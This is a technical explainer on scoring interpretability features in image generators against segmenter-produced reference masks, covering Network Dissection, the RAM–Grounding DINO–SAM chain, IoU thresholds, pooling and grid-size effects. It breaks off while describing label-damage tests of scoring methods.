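# Evaluating interpretability methods for image generators against reference masks

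## What is being compared, and why a reference is needed

Image generators are neural networks that produce pictures, either random examples of one kind of scene or pictures that match a written prompt. Researchers who study their internals often report that some quantity inside the network encodes "tree" or "sofa", meaning that it is high where the object appears in the picture and low elsewhere. Checking such a claim requires knowing where the tree is from a source other than the quantity being tested. Usually that source is a reference mask, the set of pixels that belong to the tree according to a person or, more often, a second neural network built to find objects in images. The evaluation then compares the region where the quantity is high with the region covered by the mask.

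### How a generator makes an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. After training, the generator makes pictures without the discriminator, computing each one in stages called layers. The numbers a layer puts out, called its activations, are the input to the next layer. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a GAN whose generator uses 15 convolutional layers to turn 512 random numbers into a picture of 256 × 256 pixels.

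A convolutional layer arranges its activations on a grid laid over the picture, with one number per channel at every position. In that GAN, the fourth layer has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. Each channel is called a unit, and its 64 values form the unit's activation map. The map is coarse because each value corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the finished picture.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. To train one, engineers add random noise ε of varying strength to a real image x₀, giving x_t = x₀ + σ_t ε, and the network learns to remove the noise. Generation runs from t = 1 (pure noise) to t = 0 (finished image). *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) uses 50 steps with Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used text-to-image model. The prompt enters through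 cross-attention layers, where each position of the grid draws on the prompt's words. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) attributes the lead of diffusion models over GANs partly to steadier training, which made it easier to scale them to internet-sized collections of captioned images.

Diffusion models first used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid and then enlarges it again. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the move from U-Nets to transformers in models such as SD3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. In both designs, the same network runs at every step t, so an internal variable has a different activation map at each step, and a claim about that variable has to specify the step as well as the layer.

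### Units and learned directions

Units are the obvious things to test, but a single unit may respond to several unrelated objects. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network encodes more concepts than it has numbers at each position, by using combinations of those numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the combinations. It takes the vector of activations h at one grid position and rewrites it as a sum:

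h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_n f_n

The directions f are the same for every image. The coefficients s depend on the image, and nearly all of them are zero, because the SAE keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the directions until the sum comes close to the original vector.

Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that needs only one to four steps. They ran 1.5 million prompts and recorded the change that each of four network blocks made to the activations on a 16 × 16 grid, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best SAEs have 5,120 directions, four times the length of the vector, and allow 160 of them to be active at each position. The coefficients of one direction at all 256 positions again form an activation map, so an SAE direction can take the place of a unit in any test of overlap. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025)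 treats units and SAE directions alike, along with any other internal variable that yields a single number. The word "feature" covers them all. *D-Scope* (2026) has since applied SAEs to diffusion transformers, the newer architecture for image generators.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *GAN Dissection* that a GAN's later layers compute the whole picture from an earlier layer's activations, so that layer as a whole must already contain everything visible in the picture, including the sofa, in some form. This leaves open whether one feature, or a small group of features, represents the sofa separately from everything else.

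### Masks and their overlap

A mask marks every pixel of an image as belonging to a named object or not. A threshold turns an activation map into a region of the same kind, once someone has enlarged the map to the size of the image. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two regions agree:

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a thresholded map covers 100 pixels, the mask of a sofa covers 150, and they share 50. Together they cover 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. The shared pixels make up half of the map and a third of the mask. The IoU is 1 when the regions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap.

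The ratio is lower when a name is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with whole images in place of pixels. In their example, a unit is active only on pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The name "pet" scores 1. "Dog" scores 0.67 because it excludes the cat, and "animal" scores 0.5 because it includes three images on which the unit is inactive.

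### Network Dissection

The method began with image classifiers, which are networks that assign photographs to categories such as "kitchen" or "coast". Earlier researchers had found units in them that seemed to respond to table lamps or bicycle wheels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) aimed to replace such observations with a score. They merged five existing collections of annotated images into one data set, Broden, in which most of the examples are labeled pixel by pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

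For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceeded, across all positions and images. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the annotation, kept the region above the threshold, and compared it with the masks of 1,197 concepts. They scored each pair of unit and concept by intersection over union (IoU), dividing the total intersection over the whole data set by the total union. A unit counted as a detector if its best IoU exceeded 0.04, and it was labelled with its best-scoring concept. This cut-off is less lenient than it looks, because a region that holds only 0.5% of all positions cannot fill much of a large object. Bau and colleagues also report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compared.

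To check the names, they also showed raters 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden had too few words for the simple colours and textures that units respond to there, and a unit cannot score well on a concept that the data set lacks. Some automatic names differed from the human ones without being wrong. For example, annotators had called one unit a window detector, while the automatic procedure labelled it "chequered".

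The main result of Bau and colleagues was that single units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. An earlier study had found the two equally interpretable, in which case a name for one unit would mean little. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, which replaces them with 256 new variables, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a following layer that reversed it would classify every photograph exactly as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching variable fell by 80%. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary basis for the same space. This is good evidence that the match between units and nameable things in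 that classifier isn't produced by the scoring method, but it doesn't show how the classifier uses the units.

### When the images are new

Network Dissection needs images that people have already labelled. A GAN can't take these images as input. It generates new ones from random numbers, and those have no labels. People could outline the objects by hand, but this would take a lot of work. Tinaz and colleagues, for example, name their SAE features using images generated from 40,000 prompts, and a different generator would need a new set of outlines. Researchers therefore run a segmenter, a model that marks which pixels belong to which object, on the generated images and use its output as the reference, as Bau and colleagues did for GANs in 2018.

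This still requires human labels at an earlier stage, because segmentation models need densely labelled images to train on, as Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) note in *Concept-Monitor*. The models also make mistakes. Bau and colleagues report a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts of objects for the segmenter in their 2020 study. When a feature disagrees with a mask of that quality, the mask may be wrong.

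The order of cause and effect also differs, because a unit in a classifier responds to an existing photograph, while a unit in a generator activates before the image exists. Bau and colleagues describe a unit in a kitchen generator that is active where lamp shades appear. The unit is part of the computation that draws the lamp shades, so it cannot be detecting them in a finished image. A high IoU in a generator therefore means that the feature's activity matches where the object ends up.

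With a segmenter as the reference, the whole procedure is short:

1. Generate a large set of images from random vectors or from prompts.
2. Record the activation map of each feature during generation, at chosen values of t if the generator is a diffusion model.
3. Run the segmenter on each finished image to obtain a mask for every object it finds.
4. Bring the activation map and the mask onto the same grid, and threshold the map.
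5. Compute the IoU of each feature with each object name.
6. Give the feature the name, or names, whose masks it overlaps enough.

Tinaz and colleagues store the outcome in a "concept dictionary", a table that lists the object names for each SAE feature. Some studies fix the name in advance, for instance when they test the attention map of one word in the prompt, and stop after computing the score.

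### Three questions behind one score

Researchers use the IoU score to judge whether a feature's name is right, whether an interpretability method is good, and whether the generator uses the feature. These judgments are easy to confuse, but a high IoU is stronger evidence for some than for others.

Overlap most directly tests whether a feature's name fits. Oikarinen and colleagues hold that people should be able to tell from an input-based explanation, the common kind, which inputs activate a unit and which do not. For a generator, the equivalent is to predict the activation map from the contents of the finished image. If a feature overlaps sofas of many shapes and colours in thousands of pictures, and little else, "sofa" is a good name for it. A low score is harder to interpret, because the segmenter may have missed the sofas, or the feature may follow something real that is missing from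 the list of names, such as the shadow under the furniture.

To judge a method, researchers average its score over many features or objects and compare it with the average for another method. This works only if the generator, the images and the segmenter stay the same. In 2017, Bau and colleagues instead kept the method fixed, varied the classifier, and treated the number of distinct concepts as a property of the network. The number was highest for ResNet and lowest for AlexNet. Since the score depends on both the method and the network, either could be the cause when a new method scores poorly on a new generator. The reference also limits how high a good method can score. Tinaz and colleagues found that the masks they predicted from features at the end of generation were often more accurate than the annotations used to score them. One might also want more from a method than a match with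 masks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists validity, faithfulness, causal relevance and robustness among the things to test in an interpretability claim.

Whether the generator uses the feature is a causal question. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must remove or alter the concept's role in what the model does. IoU measures only the first condition. Freiesleben, who writes mainly about predictive models, argues that units said to represent a concept often meet the first condition weakly and fail the second.

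This objection also applies to generators, even though their features act before the picture exists. Two units can depend on the same random numbers and both be active where a tree will appear, while the later layers use only one of them to draw the tree. Both units could still have the same IoU with the tree masks. Bau and colleagues distinguish such units by forcing chosen units to zero or to a high value, letting the later layers finish the picture, and measuring how much of it is tree. This measurement also relies on the segmenter, so the segmenter's errors carry over into the causal test.

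## How reference masks are produced

The pixels and the name of a reference mask often come from different software. The name can come from a fixed list used for every image, from a model that tags each finished image, or from the nouns in the prompt. The source of the name determines which objects can have a mask, however good the outlines are.

### A segmenter with a fixed list of names

For their GANs, Bau and colleagues used the segmenter from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The segmenter gives every pixel a set of labels. One names the object, such as "car", and others can name the part, such as "wheel", and the material, such as "metal".

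The network computes a description of the image on several grids, from fine to coarse. For objects and parts, it merges all the grids, which worked better in tests than the finest grid alone. For materials, it uses only the finest grid, since telling paper from plastic depends on local detail. It then scores every name on the list at each position and uses the highest-scoring name as the label.

The model's class names come from its training data. No single image collection had labels for objects, parts and materials together, so Xiao and colleagues started from Broden, the merged collection used in Network Dissection. They kept an object class only if it appeared in at least 50 images and covered at least 50,000 pixels, and they merged similar labels such as "stone" and "concrete". This left 57,095 images, including 22,210 from ADE20K, a collection of densely annotated scenes. The list has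 335 objects, 152 parts and 26 materials. Bau and colleagues describe the model they used as trained on ADE20K, with 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The two descriptions differ most on parts, so anyone who repeats the study should take the names from the model itself.

This segmenter's mean IoU on objects is low, but Xiao and colleagues report that it gives 77.1% of pixels in the same photographs the right object label. Pixel accuracy is higher because it counts every pixel equally, and most of a picture is filled by large, common things such as walls and sky, which the segmenter presumably labels well. Mean IoU counts every class equally, and many of the rarer classes pull it down. The mask of a wall is therefore more trustworthy than the mask of an unusual piece of furniture.

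A segmenter with a fixed list of labels also cannot name things that are not on the list. Xiao and colleagues ignored unlabelled regions when they trained the object labels, so the network has no output for "none of these". Bau and colleagues found a unit in a living-room GAN that is consistently active on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture. The segmenter has no name for these bars, so the unit got no confident label. Human raters agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units in that layer, and the segmenter gave no confident label to 47 of those 201. Bau and colleagues attribute some of these cases to missing names.

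Many units in a GAN are active on only part of an object, and 29 named parts cannot cover them all. Bau and colleagues therefore also added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object class to the list, which required no new training. To make these halves, they drew a box around each connected region of the class and cut the box in two. With 336 classes, this adds 1,344 names. If a unit is active on exactly the top half of every tree, and the two halves have the same area, its IoU is 0.5 with "tree" and 1 with "tree, top half".

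The halves are only a rough substitute for parts. The top half of a standing person is the head and torso, but the top half of a person lying down is one side of the body. Two people who touch form a single connected region, so the left half of that region may be one whole person.

### A tagger, a detector and SAM in sequence

A GAN that makes only living rooms needs names for the contents of living rooms. A text-to-image model can draw almost anything, and a list built from scene photographs soon runs out. For Stable Diffusion, Tinaz and colleagues used a chain of three models that Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Grounded SAM*:

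1. The Recognize Anything Model (RAM) takes the finished image and returns a list of tags.
2. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, takes the image and the tags and returns boxes, each with one of the tags attached.
3. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes the image and the boxes and returns one mask for each box.

The tag on the box becomes the name of the mask.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced RAM in *Recognize Anything*. To build its vocabulary, they extracted words and phrases from 14 million sentences in their training data and chose tags by hand from the 10,000 most frequent. The resulting 6,449 tags (4,585 after merging synonyms) cover objects, scenes, attributes and actions. A text encoder turns each tag into a vector, and a decoder compares that vector with the image to compute a score. Users can add a tag by encoding its text, without retraining the model.

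On COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs with 80 object categories, RAM had a precision of 82.9% (the share of its tags that were correct) and a recall of 66.4% (the share of the categories present that it tagged). Zhang and colleagues also report that it is weaker than specialised models at fine distinctions, such as those between car models or bird species.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) designed the second model in *Grounding DINO*. The names enter as a single text, one after another. The detector computes a vector for each position in the image and for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the text. There are usually more than 10,000 image positions and fewer than 256 tokens. It multiplies every image vector with every token vector and keeps the largest product for each position:

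score of position i = max over tokens j of (xᵢ · yⱼ)

The 900 positions with the highest scores become starting points for boxes. Six more layers use both the image and the text to adjust the boxes and match each one to a phrase. Liu and colleagues also block connections between unrelated names in the text, because otherwise "cat" could alter the vector for "table" just by appearing next to it.

The chain needs a tagger, even though the detector accepts any text, because the detector works best with a short list of names. RAM supplies one for each image. The detector's text input can hold at most 256 tokens, so thousands of names do not fit into one pass. The detector can also be less accurate than RAM when there are more categories to identify. Zhang and colleagues tested how well Grounding DINO identifies the categories in an image by itself. On COCO's 80 categories, it did better than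 RAM, with a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 86.9%. On ADE20K's 150 categories, its precision fell to 34.3% and its recall to 24.7%, while RAM reached 53.2% and 50.0%.

SAM then draws the outlines. *Vision and Language Reference Prompt into SAM for Few-shot Segmentation* (2025) describes its three modules. An image encoder processes the picture, a prompt encoder processes the points or boxes that indicate what to segment, and a mask decoder combines the two into a mask. SAM does not output class labels, so it cannot correct a box that has the wrong label.

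Ren and colleagues split the task because boxes are cheaper to annotate than masks, which gives detectors more and better training data. A box also makes the outline easier to predict because it already gives the location. They tested Grounding DINO and SAM together on 25 collections of photographs, with the names supplied. The best version scored 48.7 overall on average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards both finding the objects and outlining them well. Scores varied widely, with 77.9 for elephants, 37.2 for parts of airplanes and 8.4 for parts of houses. Features that follow parts of objects may therefore have worse reference masks than features that follow whole objects.

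### How a miss passes down the chain

If RAM misses an object, Grounding DINO never receives its name, so the object gets no box and no mask. In the final data, it looks the same as an object that is not in the picture. If Grounding DINO misses the object, there is also no mask, but the tag is still on RAM's list. If SAM makes the error, the object has a name and a mask, but the outline is wrong.

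The COCO figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. RAM found 66.4% of the categories, and Grounding DINO found 86.9% when given all 80 names. If the two models missed categories independently, about 58% (0.664 × 0.869) would survive both steps. Their misses are probably not independent, since small or half-hidden objects are hard for both. Zhang and colleagues also used Grounding DINO to clean RAM's training tags for 534 categories, so RAM may have learned to miss some of the same objects. Overlapping misses would raise the share above 58%, but not beyond RAM's 66.4%. These figures are for photographs of common objects, and generated images add further errors, which are covered in a separate section.

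If RAM falsely tags a picture "dog", Grounding DINO may find no matching region, and the error then disappears. If Grounding DINO draws a box anyway, no later step removes it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) notes that SAM's task is to return a valid mask for any prompt, so a box labelled "dog" around a cushion produces a neat outline of the cushion, labelled "dog".

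These errors are easier to trace than errors in a single network. Ren and colleagues point out that people can inspect the output of each step and filter out mistakes along the way. Researchers who save the tags and boxes with the masks can later check at which step an object was lost.

### One prompt through the chain

Tinaz and colleagues use the prompt "several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background" as an example. The table illustrates each step of the chain for this prompt. All its outputs are invented.

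| Step | Input | Illustrative output |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | the prompt | an image with four men, one of them small and far away |
| RAM | the image | man, walk, dirt road, palm tree, sky |
| Grounding DINO | the image and the five tags | three boxes for "man", two for "palm tree", one each for "dirt road" and "sky" |
| SAM | the image and the seven boxes | seven masks |
| Merging by name | the seven masks | one region each for "man", "palm tree", "dirt road" and "sky" |

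RAM never receives the prompt. It returns "sky", which the prompt does not mention, and "dirt road" where the prompt has "dirt". The tag "walk" is an action, so it drops out when the detector finds no separate object for it. The detector could instead have matched "walk" to one of the men, giving his mask a second name.

The merged region for "man" is missing the fourth man. If all four men covered the same area, a perfect feature, active on exactly those four men, would have an IoU of only 3/4 = 0.75 with this reference. The loss is smaller here because the missing man is far away and covers less area. A missing tag does more damage. Without "palm tree" on RAM's list, a feature that follows palm trees has no mask to match in this image.

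The dirt causes a different difficulty because its box covers most of the lower half of the picture and also contains the men's legs. SAM has to identify the ground as the target from the box alone, whereas a box around a single man is much less ambiguous.

### Newer models: SAM 2, SAM 3 and CLIPSeg

Grounded SAM 2 replaces SAM in the chain with its successor, SAM 2, which can also track objects through video. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a person clicked once on an object, the mean IoU was 58.5% with SAM and 66.4% with SAM 2.1. After five clicks, it was 82.1% and 84.3%. The change improves the outlines of objects that have boxes, but it doesn't recover objects that the tagger or detector missed.

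Carion and colleagues used a similar chain to start collecting training data. A captioning model supplied the phrases, an open-vocabulary detector drew boxes, and SAM 2 produced masks. People then checked every result, first for the quality of each mask and then for whether every instance of the phrase had a mask. Tinaz and colleagues used the output of their chain directly as the ground truth.

SAM 3 combines the detector and the segmenter. Its input is an image and a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and its output is a separate mask for every object that fits the phrase. It computes the score of each candidate object as a product:

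score = P(the phrase applies somewhere in the image) × P(this candidate matches, if it does)

The first factor depends on the whole image and is the same for all candidates, so the second only has to account for location. Carion and colleagues also trained the model on phrases for things that are absent from the image but easily confused with something in it. This matters for reference masks because a detector that always finds something will add false objects to the reference.

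Carion and colleagues measure accuracy with a score called cgF1, which is the product of two factors. The first, from 0 to 100, measures how well the masks match on images that contain the object. The second is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the truth about whether the object is present, and it equals 1 if every answer is right. SAM 3 scored 54.1, and they estimate human performance at 72.8. SAM 3 scored lower than humans on both factors, with 65.9 against 77.0 for the masks and 0.82 against 0.94 for presence.

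These figures are for SA-Co/Gold, a test set that Carion and colleagues assembled themselves, in which three people annotated each phrase. They do not measure how well SAM 3 performs on generated images. On the same test set, the original SAM, given boxes from a small version of Grounding DINO, scored only 3.3. That score is not an estimate for the three-model chain, because the test includes many phrases for absent objects, and a tagger would filter out most of those before they reached the detector.

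Scores also depend heavily on the test set. LLMDet, another detector combined with SAM, scored 6.5 on SA-Co/Gold but 35.1 on LVIS, an older benchmark with a curated list of categories. That is close to SAM 3's 37.2 on LVIS, so SAM 3's advantage seems to lie mainly in handling free phrases and absent objects, and it may be small for common nouns that name objects in the picture.

The human score is well short of 100 partly because phrases are ambiguous. Carion and colleagues cite "mouse", which can be an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. They therefore compared each prediction with all three annotations and counted the best match. An interpretability study usually has one mask per object, so a feature that is active on the glass but not on the frame loses IoU if the segmenter includes the frame.

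Carion and colleagues also improved the masks after SAM 3 had produced them. They trained language models that accept images to judge whether a mask is good and whether every instance has one. Using these judgments raised SAM 3's score from 54.0 to 62.3, closing about half of the gap to human performance. Such a check could be practical for someone who builds a set of reference masks once and uses it for many features.

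CLIPSeg is a simpler model that takes an image and a name and returns a score for every pixel, without drawing boxes or separating individual objects. A threshold turns the scores into a mask. Tinaz and colleagues skipped the threshold when they tested whether they could move an object to a chosen quarter of the image. They computed the centre of mass of the scores and checked which quarter it fell in. This works for a single object, but if there are two dogs on opposite sides of the image, the centre lies between them, where there may be no dog.

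### What each source of names leaves out

SAM 3, CLIPSeg and Grounding DINO all need someone to supply the names, so even with the newest segmenters, evaluators still have to choose between a fixed list, tags and prompt nouns.

A fixed list can't cover every object, and its names can be coarse. The list of Xiao and colleagues contains "person" and "earth", so the men and the dirt in the example would probably receive those names. But because the segmenter checks every image against the same list, researchers can count how often each object appears and compare two generators consistently.

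Tags cover far more of what a text-to-image model can draw, including objects the prompt didn't mention, such as the sky in the example. They leave out objects that the tagger misses or that are too specialised for its vocabulary. The tagger may also label the same kind of figure "man" in one image and "person" in another. Unless someone merges the two tags, the evidence for a feature that responds to people is split between them.

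Nouns from the prompt are only available for generators that take prompts, and they describe the request instead of the result. They leave out everything the generator added. They can also name objects that the generator omitted, or things that no mask could show, such as "background" in the example.

Tinaz and colleagues combined two of these sources. They named their features with the tags from the chain. To test how well those features predict an image's layout, they took the nouns from the prompt and dropped those the chain had not detected in the image. This removes "background" and most objects that the generator failed to draw. It also removes objects in the image that the chain missed, so the test covers only objects easy enough for the chain to find.

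## Scoring the overlap between a feature and a mask

A reference mask for a Stable Diffusion image labels each of 512 × 512 pixels yes or no. The activation map that researchers compare with it may have only 8 × 8 numbers. To score the overlap, they have to put both on the same grid, decide how high an activation must be to count as active and how much overlap counts as a match, and combine the results from thousands of images. Studies differ on all of these choices, so an IoU of 0.3 can mean quite different things in two papers.

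### Matching the grids

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues enlarge each unit's map to the size of the image and compare it with the mask pixel by pixel. This keeps all the mask's detail, but the enlarged map is only as precise as the coarse grid it came from.

The alternative is to shrink the mask to the layer's grid. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, does this to find the SAE features of SDXL Turbo that belong to a given object. SAM 3 segments the object in the generated image, and a grid cell belongs to the object if more than half of its pixels do. Comparing on the generator's own grid counts every activation exactly once, but the mask loses its fine detail.

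Tinaz and colleagues do not describe this step. Their maps have 8 × 8 cells in the middle block of the U-Net and 16 × 16 in the other two blocks they study.

### Turning the map into a region

Network Dissection used one threshold per unit, the level that only its top 0.5% of activations exceeded. In *GAN Dissection*, each pair of unit and object class has its own threshold t:

t = the value that maximises I(A; M) / H(A, M)

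For a randomly chosen pixel, A indicates whether the activation is above t, and M indicates whether the pixel belongs to the class. The joint entropy H(A, M) is the uncertainty about A and M together, in bits. The mutual information, I(A; M) = H(A) + H(M) − H(A, M), is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio I(A; M)/H(A, M) is 0 if A and M are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Bau and colleagues choose t on a separate set of images, so that the threshold isn't fitted to the images used to compute the score.

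The table shows three possible thresholds for one unit and an object that covers 20% of all pixels. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Active region | Overlap with the object | IoU | Share of pixels where map and mask agree | I/H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% of pixels | 20% of pixels | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| High | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

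The low and high thresholds give the same IoU, but I/H is higher for the high one. I/H is 0 for the very low threshold, because a region that covers everything carries no information about where the object is. This is an advantage over choosing the threshold by IoU. If a wall fills 60% of the pixels, a threshold low enough to include the whole picture gives an IoU of 0.6, which may well be higher than the IoU at any more selective threshold. I/H is also 1 for a unit that is active everywhere except on the object, but that unit's IoU is 0, so it still isn't named after the object.

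Tinaz and colleagues use a fixed threshold. They rescale the activation map to the range from 0 to 1 and keep everything above 0.1. The usual formula for this is

a′ = (a − min) / (max − min), active where a′ > 0.1

If each map is rescaled separately, its strongest cell becomes 1, however weak it was. A feature that peaks at 50 in one picture and at 0.5 in another then has an active region in both. The threshold of 0.1 removes little, because the SAEs keep only 10 or 20 features at each position, so most cells of a typical map are already zero.

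*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses the lowest possible threshold, counting every position where an SAE feature is above zero. The paper studies image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into input for a language model.

### Combining images and setting the cutoff

Bau and colleagues pool their images as in Network Dissection, dividing only once for the whole sample:

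IoU = (sum over images of |A ∩ M|) / (sum over images of |A ∪ M|)

A unit matches a class if this IoU is above 0.05 and the pixel accuracy is above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels where map and mask agree:

accuracy = (pixels in both + pixels in neither) / all pixels

When they compared their labels with human ones, they required only the IoU above 0.05.

Tinaz and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5 and set no condition on accuracy. They don't say explicitly whether they compute the IoU for each image or over the whole collection, but their description suggests they compute it for each image, because it follows a single generated image through every step until an entry is added to the concept dictionary.

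The reported results support the reading that each image has its own IoU score. The dictionary entry for one feature includes "football field", "golf course" and "backyard". An IoU above 0.5 means that the mask covers more than half of the feature's active region. If the images were pooled, football fields, golf courses and backyards would each have to fill more than half of that region, so more than a quarter of its pixels would need two or more of these labels. With a separate score for each image, the labels don't have to share pixels, because the feature can cover a football field in one image and a backyard in another.

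Three invented images show how much this matters for the name "sofa":

- In the first, the feature covers a large sofa well, with 8,000 shared pixels out of 10,000 in the union.
- In the second, it misses a small sofa of 500 pixels.
- In the third, there is no sofa, and the feature is active on 9,500 pixels of carpet.

The pooled IoU is 8,000 / (10,000 + 500 + 9,500) = 0.4. When each image is scored separately, the first picture has an IoU of 0.8, which adds "sofa" to the list. "Sofa" stays on the list despite the failure in the second picture, and the third isn't scored because it has no sofa mask.

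Pooling has a bias too, since large objects dominate the sums. But a rule that scores each image separately and requires only one match becomes easier to satisfy as the collection grows. Tinaz and colleagues use images from 40,000 prompts, and their description doesn't require a match to recur. If a feature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching some object by accident in any one image, it would be given about four names by accident. A safer rule would require a match in a minimum share of the images that contain the object.

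Ferrando and colleagues compute an IoU for each image and average it over the five images that activate the feature most. This leaves out images that contain the named object but don't activate the feature. It can also mislead about what a feature usually corresponds to. In a living-room GAN, Bau and colleagues found a unit that people called "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most. Across 1,000 images, the unit was active mostly on ceilings.

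| | GAN Dissection | Tinaz and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active if | above a threshold fitted to each unit and class | above 0.1 after rescaling | above 0 |
| Images | pooled | apparently one at a time | mean of the five most activating |
| Cutoff | IoU > 0.05 and accuracy > 0.75 | IoU > 0.5 | IoU of at least 0.2, to select features for a visual overview |

The cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.5 therefore belong to different tests. One of the clearest units in *GAN Dissection* tracks dining tables of many shapes and colours, but its pooled IoU is 0.34, which would fail a cutoff of 0.5. Comparing the number of named features in two generators requires scoring both with the same rule.

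### A feature that is always on

If a feature is active at every position in an image, its region is the whole image. The intersection with the object's mask is then the mask itself, and the union is the whole image, so the IoU equals the fraction of the image the object covers.

Under a cutoff of 0.5, a feature that is active over the whole image gets the name of any background that fills more than half of it, such as a sky or a wall, although the feature contains no information about where that background is. Tinaz and colleagues found features that are active more or less uniformly over the image at every step and in every block they studied. They suggest that these features encode the style or setting of the whole picture, and "sky" would be a poor name for a feature that encodes a painting style.

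The choice of rescaling formula can change which cells count as on. If the formula subtracts the minimum first, a map with values between 0.9 and 1.0 stretches to the full range and the cells below 0.91 switch off, so the region depends on small fluctuations. If the formula only divides by the maximum, all cells stay on. For most SAE maps the minimum is zero, and the two formulas give the same result.

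The accuracy condition in *GAN Dissection* rules out most of these matches. The always-on map agrees with the mask only on the object itself, so its accuracy, like its IoU, equals the object's share of the pixels. With a share of 0.4, the IoU is far above the 0.05 threshold, but the accuracy is below the required 0.75, so the feature doesn't match. An always-on feature could match only a class that fills more than 75% of all pixels. Pooling makes a match even less likely, because the share is then averaged over the whole sample. For example, sky may fill 60% of one picture but only 15% of the pixels in the collection.

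### An object smaller than a grid cell

An 8 × 8 grid over a 512 × 512 pixel image has cells of 64 × 64 pixels, or 4,096 pixels each. Suppose a 40 × 40 pixel object lies inside one cell, and a feature is active only in that cell. If the whole cell counts as active, the intersection has 1,600 pixels and the union has 4,096, so the IoU is 1,600/4,096 = 0.39. No feature on this grid can score higher for this object, so even a perfect feature fails a cutoff of 0.5.

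The object's position also matters. If it is centered on the corner where four cells meet, each cell contains a quarter of it. Activating all four cells then gives the highest possible IoU, 1,600/16,384 = 0.10. On a 16 × 16 grid, with cells of 32 × 32 pixels, the same object can reach 0.64 if it covers one cell completely, but only 0.39 if it lies evenly across four. Features for small objects therefore seem better in blocks with finer grids, even if they are equally good.

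Smooth enlargement, such as bilinear interpolation, changes these limits because the activation falls gradually from the centre of the active cell to the centres of its neighbours. For an object in the middle of the cell, a threshold at 59% of the peak leaves a region about the size of the object and gives an IoU of about 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 10% expands the region to almost 11,000 pixels and reduces the IoU to 0.15. A low fixed threshold therefore removes most of the score for small objects, but a fitted threshold can recover much of it.

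Shrinking the mask can instead erase the object. The object covers 39% of its cell, so the majority vote assigns the cell to the background. It also disappears on the finer grid if it lies evenly across four cells, because it covers 39% of each. On the 8 × 8 grid, a square with 45-pixel sides disappears, but one with 46-pixel sides expands to fill the entire cell.

Deleting a small object from a mask is worse than losing a data point, because the cell containing the object then counts as background. Baker uses the cells outside the mask as examples of "not this object", so when the mask is empty, every cell in the image becomes such an example. A feature that is correctly active in the object's cell then appears to be wrong. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving out objects below a certain size, or by giving each cell the fraction of its pixels that the object covers and using a score that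 accepts fractions.

### Testing the scores themselves

A score is of little use for checking a neuron's name if it stays the same when the name is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests on this idea and applied them to 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies. Each score compares a list of the neuron's activations on every example with a list of labels that mark whether the concept is present. An example can be an image, a word or a pixel.

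Both tests start from the correct labels for a neuron and damage them:

1. The missing-labels test replaces each positive label with a negative one with probability 0.5. About half of the positives remain, as if the name were too narrow ("black cat" for a neuron that is active on all cats).
2. The extra-labels test turns randomly chosen negatives into positives until there are about twice as many positives, as if the name were too broad ("animal" for a neuron that is active only on dogs).

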